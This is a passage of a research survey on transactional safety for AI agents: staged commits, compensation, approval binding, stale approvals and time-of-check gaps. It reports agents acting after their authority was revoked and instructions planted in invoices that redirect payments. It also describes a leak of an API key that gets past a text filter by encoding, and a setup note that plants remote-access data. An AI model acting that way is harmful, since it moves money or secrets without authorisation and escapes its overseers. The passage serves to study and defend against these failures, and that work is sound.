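The experimenters tested it on PM-Bench, a simulation of seven days with 80 decision points. The table gives the results for Claude Haiku 4.5, with false alarm rates converted to counts.

| Memory system | Intentions carried out on time | False alarms |
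|---|---|---|
| None added | 48% | 46 |
| Retrieval of similar past messages | 57% | 60 |
| MemoryOS, a layered memory store | 60% | 67 |
| RWM, which issues selective reminders | 57% | 13 |
| PRO-MEMORY | 64% | 6 |

Ordinary memory systems helped the model carry out more of its intentions, but also made it act at the wrong time more often. In one example, a call to an insurance desk was planned for a set time. Two of the systems compared with PRO-MEMORY retrieved the plan whenever something related came up and proposed the call too early. One of them proposed it again after the user had cancelled it. PRO-MEMORY waited, then removed the intention when the user cancelled the call.

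In tests with parts of the system switched off, discarding pending intentions at each new event lowered the benchmark's combined score by only about two points out of 100, probably because the model could still read about them in its context. Replacing the linked evidence with the most recent messages lowered Haiku's score by more than eight points and more than doubled its false alarms. This suggests that, for these models, holding on to an intention was easier than judging from the right evidence whether to act on it.

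The size of the lead is less certain. In the Haiku test, PRO-MEMORY also used an optional component that learns from the evaluator's feedback after each simulated day. The experimenters left that component off with GPT-4o, and PRO-MEMORY's combined score was 70 against 69 for RWM. All the models date from 2024 to early 2026 and ran without extended reasoning, so current models may do much better unaided.

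PRO-MEMORY also retires a one-off intention as soon as the agent *issues* the action, whereas Cohen and Levesque's agent keeps its goal until it believes it has succeeded. In the experiments, switching off this early retirement led to more false alarms because the agent repeated actions it had already done. But if the bank refuses the payment to B, an agent that follows PRO-MEMORY's rule has already dropped its intention to pay. An agent that follows Cohen and Levesque's rule still has the intention, but may send a second payment when the first is just slow. A payment agent should instead keep the payment marked as committed until it learns what happened to the order.

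## Holding back effects until they can be committed

An agent can easily drop an intended payment because nothing has left its workspace. Common agent software runs each tool call as soon as the model generates it, so the action goes from intended to executed without a check. A runtime (the software that runs an agent and its tools) can instead hold effects back until the whole task is ready. Database engineers solved a version of this problem decades ago, but they controlled all the machines involved. Most of the remaining difficulties arise because agents call tools that belong to other organizations, such as banks, airlines and email providers.

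### Transactions, two-phase commit and sagas

Engineers call the all-or-nothing property of a database transaction *atomicity*. Suppose a bank is moving €4,000 between two of its own accounts, and the power fails after the database has subtracted the money from one account but before it has added it to the other. When the database restarts, it uses its log to restore the first balance. Atomicity is one of four properties, abbreviated ACID, that database designers aim for. The others are consistency (the data satisfy the database's rules), isolation (simultaneous transactions don't disturb each other) and durability (committed changes survive a crash).

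*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) gives an example of why agents need something similar. An agent with a budget of €1,500 books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel in parallel to save time. Each booking would pass a check on its own, and both calls succeed, but the trip is €100 over budget. The agent cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable, so the user has paid €900 for a trip that won't happen.

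When a change spans several databases, engineers use *two-phase commit*:

1. **Prepare.** A coordinator asks every participant to get ready. A participant that answers yes has saved its part of the change and can no longer back out on its own.
2. **Commit.** If every participant answers yes, the coordinator records the decision to commit and tells them all to go ahead. If any participant answers no or fails to answer, the coordinator tells them all to abort.

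If the airline and the hotel both took part, the agent could compare the total price with the budget before confirming either booking. But participants that have answered yes must keep their data locked until they receive the decision, even if the coordinator crashes. As Mohammadi and colleagues point out, ordinary web services, email servers and file systems also don't offer a prepare step.

Locks are also a problem for long tasks, because everyone else has to wait. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes how database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem addressed this in 1987 with the *saga*. A saga splits a long transaction into short ones that commit separately. Each transaction *T*ᵢ has a compensating action *C*ᵢ. If *T*₃ fails, the system runs *C*₂ and then *C*₁, so the full sequence is *T*₁, *T*₂, *C*₂, *C*₁.

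Two-phase commit holds back every action until all of them can take effect. A saga lets each action take effect and offsets it later if necessary. This approach requires much less cooperation from other companies, but outsiders can see the result of an action *T*₁, and act on it, before the compensating action *C*₁ offsets it.

### How Cordon stages a task

*Cordon* treats a whole task as one transaction, even if it takes many model turns and retries. The system sits where the agent's software sends out tool calls. At that point the arguments are known but nothing has happened yet. It works in three phases:

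1. **Prepare.** File changes go into *shadow state*, a private view of the workspace. The agent sees its own edits there while the real files stay as they were. Messages, network requests and other external effects go into an *outbox*, which records each one's destination, content and authorisation, along with a key that prevents the system from sending it twice. Cordon also records which results the agent used to produce which later ones. This record is called *lineage*.
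2. **Validate.** Cordon checks the lineage, the agent's authority and all the pending changes together.
3. **Commit or abort.** To commit, Cordon copies the shadow changes into the real workspace and releases the approved effects from the outbox. To abort, it discards the shadow changes and cancels the effects.

The rule for committing a transaction *T* is

commit(*T*) ⇒ valid(*T*, *C*<sub>t</sub>) ∧ staged(*E*) ∧ recoverable(*W*, *D*).

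The arrow means "only if" and ∧ means "and". *E* stands for the external effects, and *W* and *D* for the local writes and deletions. *C*<sub>t</sub> combines the user's intent, the agent's authority and the system's policy at time *t*, because the user may withdraw a request while the agent is working on it. The effects have to be staged because validation can't stop an email that has already gone out. The local changes have to be recoverable so that Cordon can repair the workspace if it crashes while copying them.

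Cordon can make the local changes all at once, but it has to release external effects one by one and can't recall them. Before committing, it writes a list of everything it is about to do. After a crash, it compares the list with the staged files and either finishes copying them or rolls back. If a command was still running when the system crashed, a person has to review what happened, because Cordon can't determine how far the command got.

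In the invoice case, the system would hold the ledger entry "B paid" in shadow state and the transfer in the outbox. If the user cancelled the payment before the commit, the system would discard both, and the company's books would not show a payment that was never sent.

### Harmless calls that add up to a leak

The main example in *Cordon* is an agent that investigates an outage. It reads application logs that contain an API key, runs commands to summarise the failures, writes a note on how to fix them, and prepares a Slack message for the engineers on call. An investigator has to read logs, summarising text is routine, and the team expects to hear about the outage. But the summary comes from logs that contain the key, and the message would carry the summary outside.

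A system that checks one call at a time has no good place to stop this. When the agent reads the log, it hasn't sent anything. When it sends the message, the check covers only the message text. A filter that searches the text for the key will miss it if the agent has encoded it or split it up. Cordon instead checks the recorded path

log → summary → Slack message.

The path begins at a result that contains a secret and ends at an external destination. Unless the agent has authority to send such material there, the transaction is invalid and the message stays in the outbox. Lineage also shows that the account number came from the text of the invoice, information that a gateway lacks if it receives only "transfer €4,000 to account C".

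The drawback is that lineage records influence, which is much broader than copying. The sentence "the database ran out of connections at 3:14" reveals no secret, but it comes from the same log and so has the same lineage. A strict policy would hold it back too, and the agent would need permission to tell engineers about the outage they had asked it to investigate. The evaluation in *Cordon* counts approval requests only for risky tasks, so it doesn't show how often this would happen in normal work.

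### The 45-workflow test

The experimenters wrote 45 workflows that each led to a harmful effect, combining nine kinds of existing defence with five kinds of risk. In one, a setup note leads the agent to run a routine-looking helper command that adds data to a file controlling remote access to the computer. In another, a cleanup command deletes a very large number of files, all in a folder it is allowed to change.

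A plain agent committed the harmful effect in all 45 workflows, and Cordon intercepted all 45 before commit. Adapters that imitated the existing defences stopped 14 before commit, missed 26, and detected 5 only after commit.

These results show that Cordon works as designed, but they are weak evidence that it is three times as good as the alternatives. The same people built the workflows and the adapters, and they chose risks that become visible only when a system checks several steps together, as Cordon does. The figure of 14 is also a total across nine kinds of defence, each tested on five workflows. It doesn't show how many workflows a company would stop if it used several defences at once, as most would. A better test would let outsiders who know how Cordon works design workflows to evade it.

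The table shows the overhead on the same workflows, including time spent waiting for approval. The experiments covered approval, rejection and a mix of the two.

| Mode | Mean time per task | Model calls, all tasks | Tokens, all tasks | Approval requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 25.6 s | 162 | 1.89 million | 0 |
| Cordon, approving | 31.4 s | 119 | 1.36 million | 45 |
| Cordon, rejecting | 23.6 s | 125 | 1.42 million | 36 |
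| Cordon, mixed | 31.1 s | 127 | 1.45 million | 40 |

Without the approval wait, Cordon was about a quarter faster than the plain agent. The paper attributes the savings to harmful runs that Cordon cut short, so they shouldn't be expected in ordinary work. That explanation is incomplete, since the approving runs used the fewest model calls.

Cordon didn't reduce the agent's success on two standard benchmarks without planted risks. The agent scored 90.0% with Cordon and 87.5% without it on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, and 100% either way on a selection of command-line tasks. In 15 trials where an agent had made a mistake in local files, Cordon rolled back in a median of 4 milliseconds and the agent could always continue. The restore command in Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, left a median of 73 differences because it ignores untracked files, and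 the agent could never continue. A more thorough Git cleanup worked in 12 of the 15 trials but didn't restore changed file permissions.

### Running a tool and settling its effects

Cordon delays all external effects, but some tasks can't proceed without the result of an earlier action. An agent booking travel needs to know that it has a flight before it books a hotel for the same dates. Atomix, the system by Mohammadi and colleagues, therefore separates running a tool from *settling* its effects, which means making them final or cancelling them. It runs some tools immediately and settles their effects later.

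In the Atomix paper's example, an agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a rental car and then sends a confirmation email. Atomix uses an adapter, a short piece of code written for each tool, to identify what kind of effect the tool has.

| Effect | When the agent calls the tool | On commit | On abort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refundable flight hold | Atomix runs it | Atomix accepts it as final | Atomix cancels it |
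| Hotel with a cancellation fee | Atomix runs it | Atomix accepts it as final | Atomix cancels it, and the user loses the fee |
| Confirmation email | Atomix holds it and tells the agent that it is queued | Atomix sends it | Atomix discards it |

If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations in reverse order, as in a saga. It doesn't send the email about the trip, because it stages that email, holding it back until it can be committed.

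Before settling, Atomix *seals* the transaction, which means that the agent can't add anything to it. It then checks whether other agents are still working on the same things. Each transaction has a number *e* that reflects its place in time, and each resource *r*, such as a hotel booking, has a counter called its *frontier*. Atomix commits the transaction only if

frontier(*r*) ≥ *e*

for every resource it has read or changed. The software that coordinates the agents raises the frontier to *e* only after all earlier transactions on that resource have finished. If one of them changed something the agent had read, Atomix aborts and tries again with the new information.

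In a test of this, several agents worked on the same order, some cancelling it and others changing the address. Four agents that locked the order only during each call produced an average of 4.9 conflicting results per run. Atomix produced none in 100 runs. Locking the order for the whole task also prevented conflicts, but each agent waited 112 milliseconds on average, and much longer if the agent holding the lock was running a language model.

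The results for recovery from faults are less clear, and how much Atomix helps depends heavily on how the faults occur. On τ-bench's retail tasks, with a 30% chance of a fault at each tool call, Atomix finished 17 of 30 tasks cleanly. Six other methods finished at most 7%, but another, which restores a saved state and reruns the steps, effectively tied with Atomix at 16 of 30. When faults came in bursts instead of independently, at an overall rate of about 12%, Atomix finished 20 tasks and an agent with no protection finished 18.

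Atomix's handling of irreversible effects is more convincing. The experimenters aborted tasks for five reasons, such as a failed tool or a timeout, and counted the emails that went out anyway. Of 500 emails that should not have gone out, the saga method sent 400 and the method that restores a saved state sent 200. Atomix sent none, and it delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out. Two other methods also sent none, but they needed about 50 and 30 lines of special code for each tool, compared with 17 for Atomix. Atomix itself adds less than 8 microseconds of delay per step.

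### Validated work and undoing after the fact

*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) applies the idea of a transaction to an agent that analyses data. The agent explores the files, writes and runs code, and validates the result. Only validated results enter its workspace and memory. If validation fails, the system discards the attempt and the agent tries again, up to twice. Part of the validation uses a small language model to calculate how probable the agent's code is with and without the evidence from the exploration. If the evidence makes little difference, the code probably isn't based on it.

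On a benchmark of 104 data-analysis tasks, the agent scored 74.6%, while Anthropic's Claude Code scored 64.0% with the same underlying model. With a stronger model, the scores were 77.4% and 74.2%. On one group of tasks, leaving failed attempts in the workspace and memory lowered the score from 90.0% to 78.3%. Discarding failed work therefore seems useful even where safety isn't at stake. But these tasks involve only data files, and the scores measure answer quality. Sun and colleagues also intend their transactions to cover external actions, but the experiments didn't test these.

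RAC, the system by Perera and colleagues, lets each tool call take effect immediately and records it in a log. When a call fails, RAC retries it, then looks for another tool that could do the same job. If that fails too, it works backwards through the log and compensates for each completed action, for example by calling "cancel flight" for "book flight". Developers can list these pairs in advance. If they haven't, RAC uses a language model to find them. After compensating, it reports what it has undone to the agent, so the agent doesn't have to work out how to recover.

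In the hardest test, an agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed. The correct response was to cancel the first two. RAC did this in two of three runs, and an ordinary agent never did, even with instructions on how to recover. But with a stronger model, RAC failed all three runs. Three runs are too few to explain why, but they show that a stronger model doesn't automatically make compensation reliable.

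*SagaLLM* (2025) also compensates, but it has a language model plan the whole task in advance. It orders the compensations using a graph of which steps depend on which. When Perera and colleagues gave it a scheduling task that had become impossible and removed the usual limits, it carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before stopping. They had to repair parts of the SagaLLM code to run it, so the original might have done better. Compensations are themselves actions, so 34,000 cancellations would have real consequences outside a test.

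*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tries to make undoing safer by checking in advance that an action can be reversed. Before a tool runs, POLAR uses a catalogue written by hand to look for a sequence of actions that would reverse the call. It scores the sequence by its weakest step and blocks the call if the score is below 0.80. Average results improved in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and task type. Stronger models often did worse with POLAR, and one fell from 0.38 to 0.17 on retail tasks. This isn't surprising, because many useful actions are hard to reverse. If the catalogue listed bank transfers as irreversible, POLAR would block every invoice payment, including correct ones. Staging suits such actions better because it delays them without forbidding them.

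Neither approach is common yet. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, found that only 27 of the 435 works it examined offered any way to roll back.

### Where systems place the commit point

"Commit" refers to a different moment in almost every one of these systems. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a test of how agents recover from faults, distinguishes sending a request from the change the remote service makes, and calls only the change committed. It also distinguishes both from the task's goal, such as a correctly reconciled account. *When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) uses the word for the moment when a database change becomes durable, and requires the evidence and permissions behind the change to be valid at that moment.

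Two other designs have the agent prepare an exact action first. The design in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reserves the action, performs it, and records the commit along with the observed change. The design in *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) has three possible outcomes. "Commit" requires a valid receipt, "deny" means a check failed before anything happened, and "indeterminate" means the action may have happened but there is no valid receipt.

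The table shows what each use of the word would imply for the payment to B.

| Source | What "commit" means | Status of the payment at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | A validated result enters the workspace | At most intended, since only the agent's own files have changed |
| Cordon | Local changes become real and external effects go out | Committed, while the ledger entry is already executed |
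| Atomix | Effects become final | Committed if Atomix was holding the payment, but already executed if the tool ran earlier |
| He and Yu | A database change becomes durable | The ledger entry is executed, but the money may not have moved |
| *Runtime Authorization* | The system records a successful action and its observed result | Executed |
| *Cross-Interface Authorization* | The action has a valid receipt | Executed if the receipt confirms that B has the money |
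| Sah and colleagues | The remote service has made the change | Executed |

In two-phase commit, the payment would remain intended while the participants prepared and become committed when the coordinator recorded its decision. RAC has no equivalent moment, because each tool takes effect when the agent calls it.

The differences matter when people combine these systems. If a data agent and a payment system write to the same log, "committed" could mean that a spreadsheet has passed a check or that money is leaving the account. "Not committed" is just as ambiguous, because an uncommitted action may already have had effects. In Atomix, the hotel has the reservation before the transaction commits, and may have turned away another guest by then.

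An agent can also treat an action as committed before it is. In an example from He and Yu, an agent stores the belief "order placed" before the database has confirmed the order. If the database then rejects it, the agent continues to plan around an order that doesn't exist. In their design, the agent can adopt the belief only when it has a receipt.

### Where staging fails

Staging works only for tools that the runtime controls. Cordon blocks a tool that can't describe its effects, or records that the effect is outside its control. Blocking is safer but makes many tools unusable. Atomix depends on adapters to describe effects correctly, and it was tested with errors deliberately introduced into them. When an adapter listed too few of the resources a tool affects, 66 of 200 trials ended in conflicts. When it misstated the kind of effect, 17 of 200 trials released an irreversible effect. Listing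 too many resources only made agents wait for each other.

Tool publishers provide little of the information that adapters need. Trofimov and Novikov examined the descriptions of 98,291 tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common interface between agents and tools. The protocol lets publishers add four yes-or-no hints, such as whether a tool is destructive. None covers how to undo a call, how to check whether it worked, or whether the tool can prepare an action and wait. The hint about destructiveness doesn't apply to tools that only read, and only 12.9% of the tools had a meaningful one. For everything else, somebody has to write a correct adapter by hand.

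Holding back an action also causes a problem when the agent needs its result. A notice that an email is queued is enough if the email is the last step, but an agent that needs to read the reply can't continue until the email is sent. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of an agent that negotiates for a user and can't learn how the other side will react without making an offer. Some services provide price quotes, which let the agent check its budget without buying anything, or reservations that expire by themselves, which hold a seat while the agent decides. If the travel agent had known both prices before it paid for the flight, it would have noticed that €900 and €700 together exceed €1,500. Where a service offers neither quotes nor reservations, the agent has to act first, and a person may need to decide whether the action is worth the risk.

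Compensation can also fail. The airline's cancellation page may be down, or the refund may arrive without the booking fee. Atomix marks such cases as unresolved so that an operator can deal with them, and RAC reports the error to the user. In an experiment with this marking turned off and 30% of compensations made to fail, Atomix listed 36 of 600 transactions as clean when they weren't. RAC also has a dangerous default, since it assumes that a tool has no side effects if it can't find a compensation for it. Sending an email has no compensation because it can't be undone, so RAC would skip it during a rollback as if it had done nothing.

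Even a successful compensation may not reverse every effect. Waghmare and Sufi found that the documented way to undo a Git commit didn't fully restore a merge that had been in progress. People outside the system may also have acted on the original effect, as B does when it orders materials because it expects a payment. None of the systems that Trofimov and Novikov compared can control such reactions.

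Staging can't make several irreversible effects happen together, either. Suppose the agent has to pay B and also pay a courier to collect the goods. Atomix releases the payments one after the other. If the first succeeds and the second keeps failing, Atomix can only stop and record which one went out. Only two-phase commit, with both banks taking part, would remove the problem. Without it, the order of the payments matters. If the courier isn't worth paying unless B has the money, the agent should pay B first and wait for confirmation. A timeout makes this harder, because the agent may not know whether the first payment succeeded.

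A validator can catch only the faults its policy covers. Atomix doesn't check whether a task makes sense. In a test with 22 invalid tasks, it committed all 22, but it committed none after the experimenters added a check for the specific fault. Cordon's rule likewise requires a transaction to be valid under the operator's policy. If that policy only limits how many files a task may delete, the task could still delete a single irreplaceable file.

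A policy that stops the transfer to C but allows the transfer to B is harder to write than it looks. "Never pay an account number that comes from an invoice" would stop both if the company had taken B's number from the same invoice. "Pay only accounts in the supplier records" is better, provided that the agent can't edit those records. If it can, an instruction in the invoice could lead it to update B's account number first, and the later payment to C would then pass validation. To prevent this, the policy would have to require separate authorisation for that update.

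## Keeping the executed action the same as the approved one

Staging gives a system time to check a payment before releasing it, but an approval protects the company only if it applies to the payment that goes out. The agent may send something other than what the approver saw, or the facts behind the approval may change before the money moves. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories that describe such failures in three agent products, all since fixed. In twelve, the approval did not cover what the agent executed, although nothing had changed between approval and execution. In the other five, the system still accepted the approval after the facts it depended on had changed, for example when an approved script was rewritten.

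### What an approval has to specify

Suppose a manager approves "pay B's invoice". Those words don't specify an amount, an account or a date, so a transfer of €40,000 to any account in B's name would match them. A usable approval has at least six parts.

| Part | In the invoice case | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Action | One bank transfer | The agent sets up a monthly payment |
| Arguments | €4,000, for this invoice | The agent pays the wrong amount |
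| Recipient | B's full account number | The money goes to another account under B's name |
| Assumed state | Version 7 of B's supplier record, with the invoice unpaid | The approval still works after someone changes the record |
| Time limit | Thursday at 17:00 | A forgotten approval works months later |
| Single use | One transfer | The agent pays twice |

*The Action Evidence Boundary for Consequential Agent Effects* (Schrock, 2026) proposes a procedure for enforcing such a list. It is an Internet-Draft, one person's working proposal and not an adopted standard. In the proposal, the last component that can still withhold the payment writes its own description of the action. It fills in every *material field*, meaning any field that could alter the result if changed, from facts it controls. It then compares the approval with this description, makes its own decision, marks the approval as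 used, records that it is about to send the payment, and sends it. No later software may change the description.

The component has to write the description itself because an agent could otherwise submit a correct description of the approved payment together with a different payment. The system also has to mark the approval as used before it sends the payment. If it sent the payment first and crashed before marking the approval, the approval would still look unused after a restart, and the system might pay again.

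### Approving a plan, a tool call or an effect

A manager can approve a plan, such as "pay this week's invoices", with one decision, but the agent then fills in most of the table. Approving a tool call fixes the function and its arguments, but an argument may be a name that later refers to something else. If the manager approves a call to pay "supplier B", the payment program looks up B's account number when it runs, and someone may have edited the number by then. Similarly, if the manager approves a call that runs a script by its file name, the computer runs whatever the file contains at that point. Santos-Grueiro found that LangChain and OpenHands, two toolkits for building agents, run an approved call without rereading either the approval or the outside state.

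If the manager approves the final effect, "€4,000 moves from our account to this account number", the system has nothing left to look up. This works only if some component can determine the effect in advance. A payment service can, but a tool that runs arbitrary commands often can't. Approving effects one at a time also requires more decisions, so people often want to approve limits once and let software check each purchase against them.

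### Signed payment mandates

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, does this for online shopping. Its specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses *mandates*, digitally signed records of what a user has authorised. A checkout mandate covers what the agent buys and goes to the merchant, while a payment mandate covers the payment and goes to the companies that handle it. Either kind can be *open*, containing the user's conditions, or *closed*, authorising an exact purchase.

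AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets near the stage for at most $1,000 and won't be there when they go on sale. The purchase would go like this:

1. The agent repeats back what it has understood. The user confirms it on a *trusted surface*, a screen run by ordinary code with no language model involved, and signs open mandates. These name the agent's cryptographic key, so that no other agent can use them.
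2. When the tickets go on sale, the merchant signs a description of the exact purchase.
3. The agent signs closed mandates for that purchase. They include a hash of the merchant's description, a short code that would come out differently if anyone changed the price or the seats.
4. The merchant checks the checkout mandate against the user's conditions, and the company supplying the payment credential does the same with the payment mandate. If both accept, the purchase goes ahead, and the agent receives signed receipts.

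A user who is present signs the closed mandates directly. The merchant can require an absent user to come back and confirm, for instance if the conditions don't identify a specific product. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) can carry these mandates between agents and shops. It requires the checkout mandate to contain the merchant's signed authorisation. The mandate's signature therefore covers the merchant's signature too, so neither side can later substitute a different basket.

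Keeping the user's conditions separate from the purchase helps settle disputes. If the agent bought tickets for $1,200, the closed mandate broke the conditions and somebody failed to check it. If it bought bad seats for $900 and the conditions didn't mention seats, the fault lies in how the agent or the user wrote the conditions.

The rule on single use is weaker. The specification forbids the agent to present another open mandate until it has received a rejection of the previous one, so that one permission can't authorize several purchases. But this rule relies on the shopping agent to follow it, and AP2 treats that agent as a potential attacker. The recommended short expiry limits the damage, but it would be safer for the companies that check mandates to record which ones have been used, as Schrock's procedure requires.

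The names of AP2's mandates have changed since the launch, but older articles, such as PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*, still refer to intent, cart and payment mandates. Work on a standard now continues at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, which sets technical standards for card payments, is developing its own way to show merchants, banks and card networks what a consumer authorised an agent to do. The AP2 documentation lists real-time bank transfers as a future addition, so the invoice agent could not yet rely on the protocol to pay B.

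### Stale approvals

A *stale approval* is permission given for circumstances that have changed by the time the action runs. Suppose the manager approves the payment to B on Tuesday, when B's supplier record is at version 7. On Wednesday somebody changes the account number, updating the record to version 8, and on Thursday the agent pays.

If the approval named only B, the money goes to the new account, which may belong to a fraudster. If it named the old account number, the payment matches the approval exactly but is still wrong, because it goes to the old account, which B may have closed. In both cases the system should stop and ask again. It can do so if the approval includes the record's version number, because the payment service then pays only if the record is still at version 7.

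This version check doesn't detect when the manager withdraws the approval. If nobody changes the supplier record, version 7 still matches and the payment goes out. Santos-Grueiro gives the example of an agent that prepares a software release whose only approval is then revoked. The software and its destination haven't changed, so the version check passes.

Checking both facts separately isn't enough either. Suppose Ana approves the payment at version 7, the record moves to version 8, and Ben approves the payment at version 8 but then withdraws his approval. A check for an approval still in force finds Ana's, and a separate check for an approval of the current version finds Ben's. Both checks succeed, although nobody whose approval still stands has approved the new account number.

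The mistake lies in the order of two logical quantifiers. Let *J* stand for an approval together with its evidence, and *i* for a condition it has to meet. The separate checks establish

∀*i* ∃*J* valid(*J*, *i*),

which means that for every condition, some approval meets it. The payment needs

∃*J* ∀*i* valid(*J*, *i*),

which means that one approval meets every condition. Santos-Grueiro's design has five conditions. The permission must still be in force, the facts it assumed must still hold, any earlier steps must be complete, the request must match the permitted action exactly, and nobody may have cancelled the branch of work it belongs to. Each piece of evidence names the approval it belongs to, so the system can't combine Ana's with Ben's. If a third manager has validly approved the payment at version 8, it can go ahead despite the two useless approvals.

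### Why separate checking and acting can fail

Even when the check is complete, the payment happens later. *Atomic Decision Boundaries* (Fernandez, 2026) proves that a system that checks and acts in separate steps cannot always match one that does both in a single step.

In the model, a system moves from state to state. Adm(*s*, *a*) is true when action *a* is permissible in state *s*. Some moves belong to the agent and others to its environment, such as a colleague editing the supplier record. A *split* system makes a decision in one move and carries it out in another. An *atomic* system does both in a single move, so nothing can happen in between. The proof needs two assumptions:

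1. Permissibility depends on the state. For some *s* and *a*, the system correctly allows *a*, but a change *e* in the environment would make *a* impermissible.
2. The environment can change at any point between the decision and the action. The system can neither prevent nor delay this, and it can't foresee it.

A split system can then go through the following sequence:

*s* —decide(*a*)→ *s*<sub>D</sub> —*e*→ *s*\* —execute(*a*)→ *T*(*s*\*, *a*).

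The system checks version 7 and records "allow". A colleague then changes the account number, and the payment is no longer permissible in the new state *s*\*. The system still acts on the recorded decision, producing *T*(*s*\*, *a*). An atomic system can't make this error. It either pays before the change, while the payment is still permissible, or checks *s*\* after the change and doesn't pay.

A better policy would not help the split system, because its decision was right for the state it observed. Checking again just before paying doesn't solve the problem, since the second check and the payment are still separate moves and the state can change between them.

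The theorem is less striking than it sounds, because its second assumption lets the environment act in exactly the gap that defines a split system. It doesn't show that any of the usual remedies fail, since Fernandez counts a system as atomic if it closes the gap with a lock or a database transaction. The paper's wording of the first assumption also has a small slip, which allows the permissible action and the action that becomes impermissible to differ. The proof works only if they are the same, as in the version above.

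The result is still useful for finding overlooked gaps. Two-phase commit can make a payment and its ledger entry take effect together, but the policy check may have happened earlier, against an older state. Fernandez classes several common permission systems as split, including the one Amazon uses for its cloud services, and Fernandez's own Agent Control Protocol as atomic. That protocol uses up a single-use token at the same time as it updates its own ledger, but this wouldn't stop a remote bank's records from changing.

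### Checks at the moment of execution

A version check can be atomic if the component that holds the version number also makes the change, because it can then compare and write in a single operation. In the invoice case, however, the manager's approval is in one system, the supplier record is in another, and the money is at a bank.

Santos-Grueiro handles separate owners with a *reservation*. The approval service issues a short-lived permission for the exact action, and the service making the change uses it up in the same operation as the change. Once the reservation exists, withdrawing approval could presumably come too late to stop the action, but only until the reservation expires. If the approval service is down, even a legitimate action doesn't happen. The checks added less than a millisecond on average to operations that took about 50 milliseconds.

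The company can use a reservation to move a payment into its own outgoing queue, but it can't make the bank take part. Schrock's draft likewise doesn't guarantee atomicity between a local record and an unrelated provider. The company can put the full account number in the order to the bank. Then a late change to the supplier record can't redirect the money to an unapproved account, although the payment may still go to an outdated one.

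Santos-Grueiro also tested whether models recognise on their own when they lose authority. In 18 tasks, the prompt stated the authorisation rule and a fact then changed. A timely notice of the change prevented nearly all unauthorised actions by GPT and by Anthropic's Fable and Sonnet, and fewer by Qwen and Gemma. Without a notice, all five models mostly went ahead, even when they had a tool that would have shown them the change.

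In a coding experiment, GPT, Fable and Sonnet fixed bugs and published the results, but twelve of the publications had lost their approval. A version check let all twelve through, while the full check blocked them. In eleven of the twelve cases, the agent then published to a test site for which it had separate permission, as its instructions allowed. In another experiment, the check refused 28 changes that the standard LangChain software made without authority. The model had no turn between the loss of authority and the change, so even a careful model could not have prevented them.

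### How often agents act on outdated information

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, built a benchmark of 66 tasks in banking, messaging, travel and office work. They judged by hand that 56 contain a step that reads something and a later step that assumes it hasn't changed. They tried three defences on an agent running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024:

- Rewriting the user's request to discourage such sequences lowered the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
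- An automatic monitor caught 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's own solutions, but only 14% in the agent's plans.
- Merging two tool calls into one shortened the average gap between them from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

Together, the defences lowered the share of executed runs with a vulnerability from 12% to 8%. On 66 tasks, that is about three fewer runs, which is weak evidence of improvement. The 12% is also hard to reconcile with the plans, since 55 of the 66 (83%) were vulnerable. The shorter gap is a clearer result. Lilienthal and Hong call the merged calls atomic, but a system with a gap of 0.07 seconds is still split by Fernandez's definition.

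The gap is much longer for agents that operate a web browser. Such an agent looks at a page, spends several seconds choosing an action, and then clicks on a page that may have changed. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-source agents on nine purpose-built cases and five real websites.

| What changes while the agent is choosing | Agents that went wrong |
|---|---|
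| The layout, so that a click lands on something else | 7 of 10 |
| A price or the number of items left | 10 of 10 |
| The validity of a time-limited step, such as entering a one-time code | 10 of 10 |

The three agents that coped with layout changes select a button by its identity in the page's code instead of its position on the screen. This doesn't help when the button stays the same but the price beside it rises.

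Jiang and colleagues' defence records every relevant change to the page while the agent is choosing an action. Just before the action, the software checks the record. If it finds a change, it cancels the action and alerts the user. They tested the defence on one agent, running each of the 14 cases ten times. The share of cases in which the agent went wrong fell from 100% to 0%, while a warning in the prompt made no measurable difference. The check added less than 0.05 seconds per step.

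A gap of about 0.13 seconds remains, down from about 10 seconds of planning. If relevant changes arrived at random about once an hour, the chance of one falling in the gap would drop from about 0.28% to 0.004%. A hostile page doesn't change at random, but Jiang and colleagues argue that its owner can't predict when the agent will finish planning.

The 0% counts only wrong actions, not completed tasks, so an agent that always stopped would also score 0%. Many pages change constantly for harmless reasons, such as rotating advertisements, and the check can interrupt the agent each time. The check also can't detect a new price on the seller's computer that the page doesn't yet show. Only the seller can compare the displayed price with the new one, as merchants do with AP2's checkout mandates. For changes within the page, Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers let an agent attach conditions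 to an action and carry out the action only if the conditions still hold.

### Scoring proposed and executed actions separately

When a check blocks a wrong payment, the agent has still tried to make it. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts requests and executions separately. In its example, one agent passes on a claim that a $100 expense has been approved. A second agent, which can't see whether the claim is true, decides whether to request payment, seek confirmation or do nothing. The payment tool checks the approval's signatures and rejects invalid ones.

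The table shows how often each model requested the action when the claim was false and the approval was invalid, and how often the tool carried it out.

| Model | Requested | Executed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |
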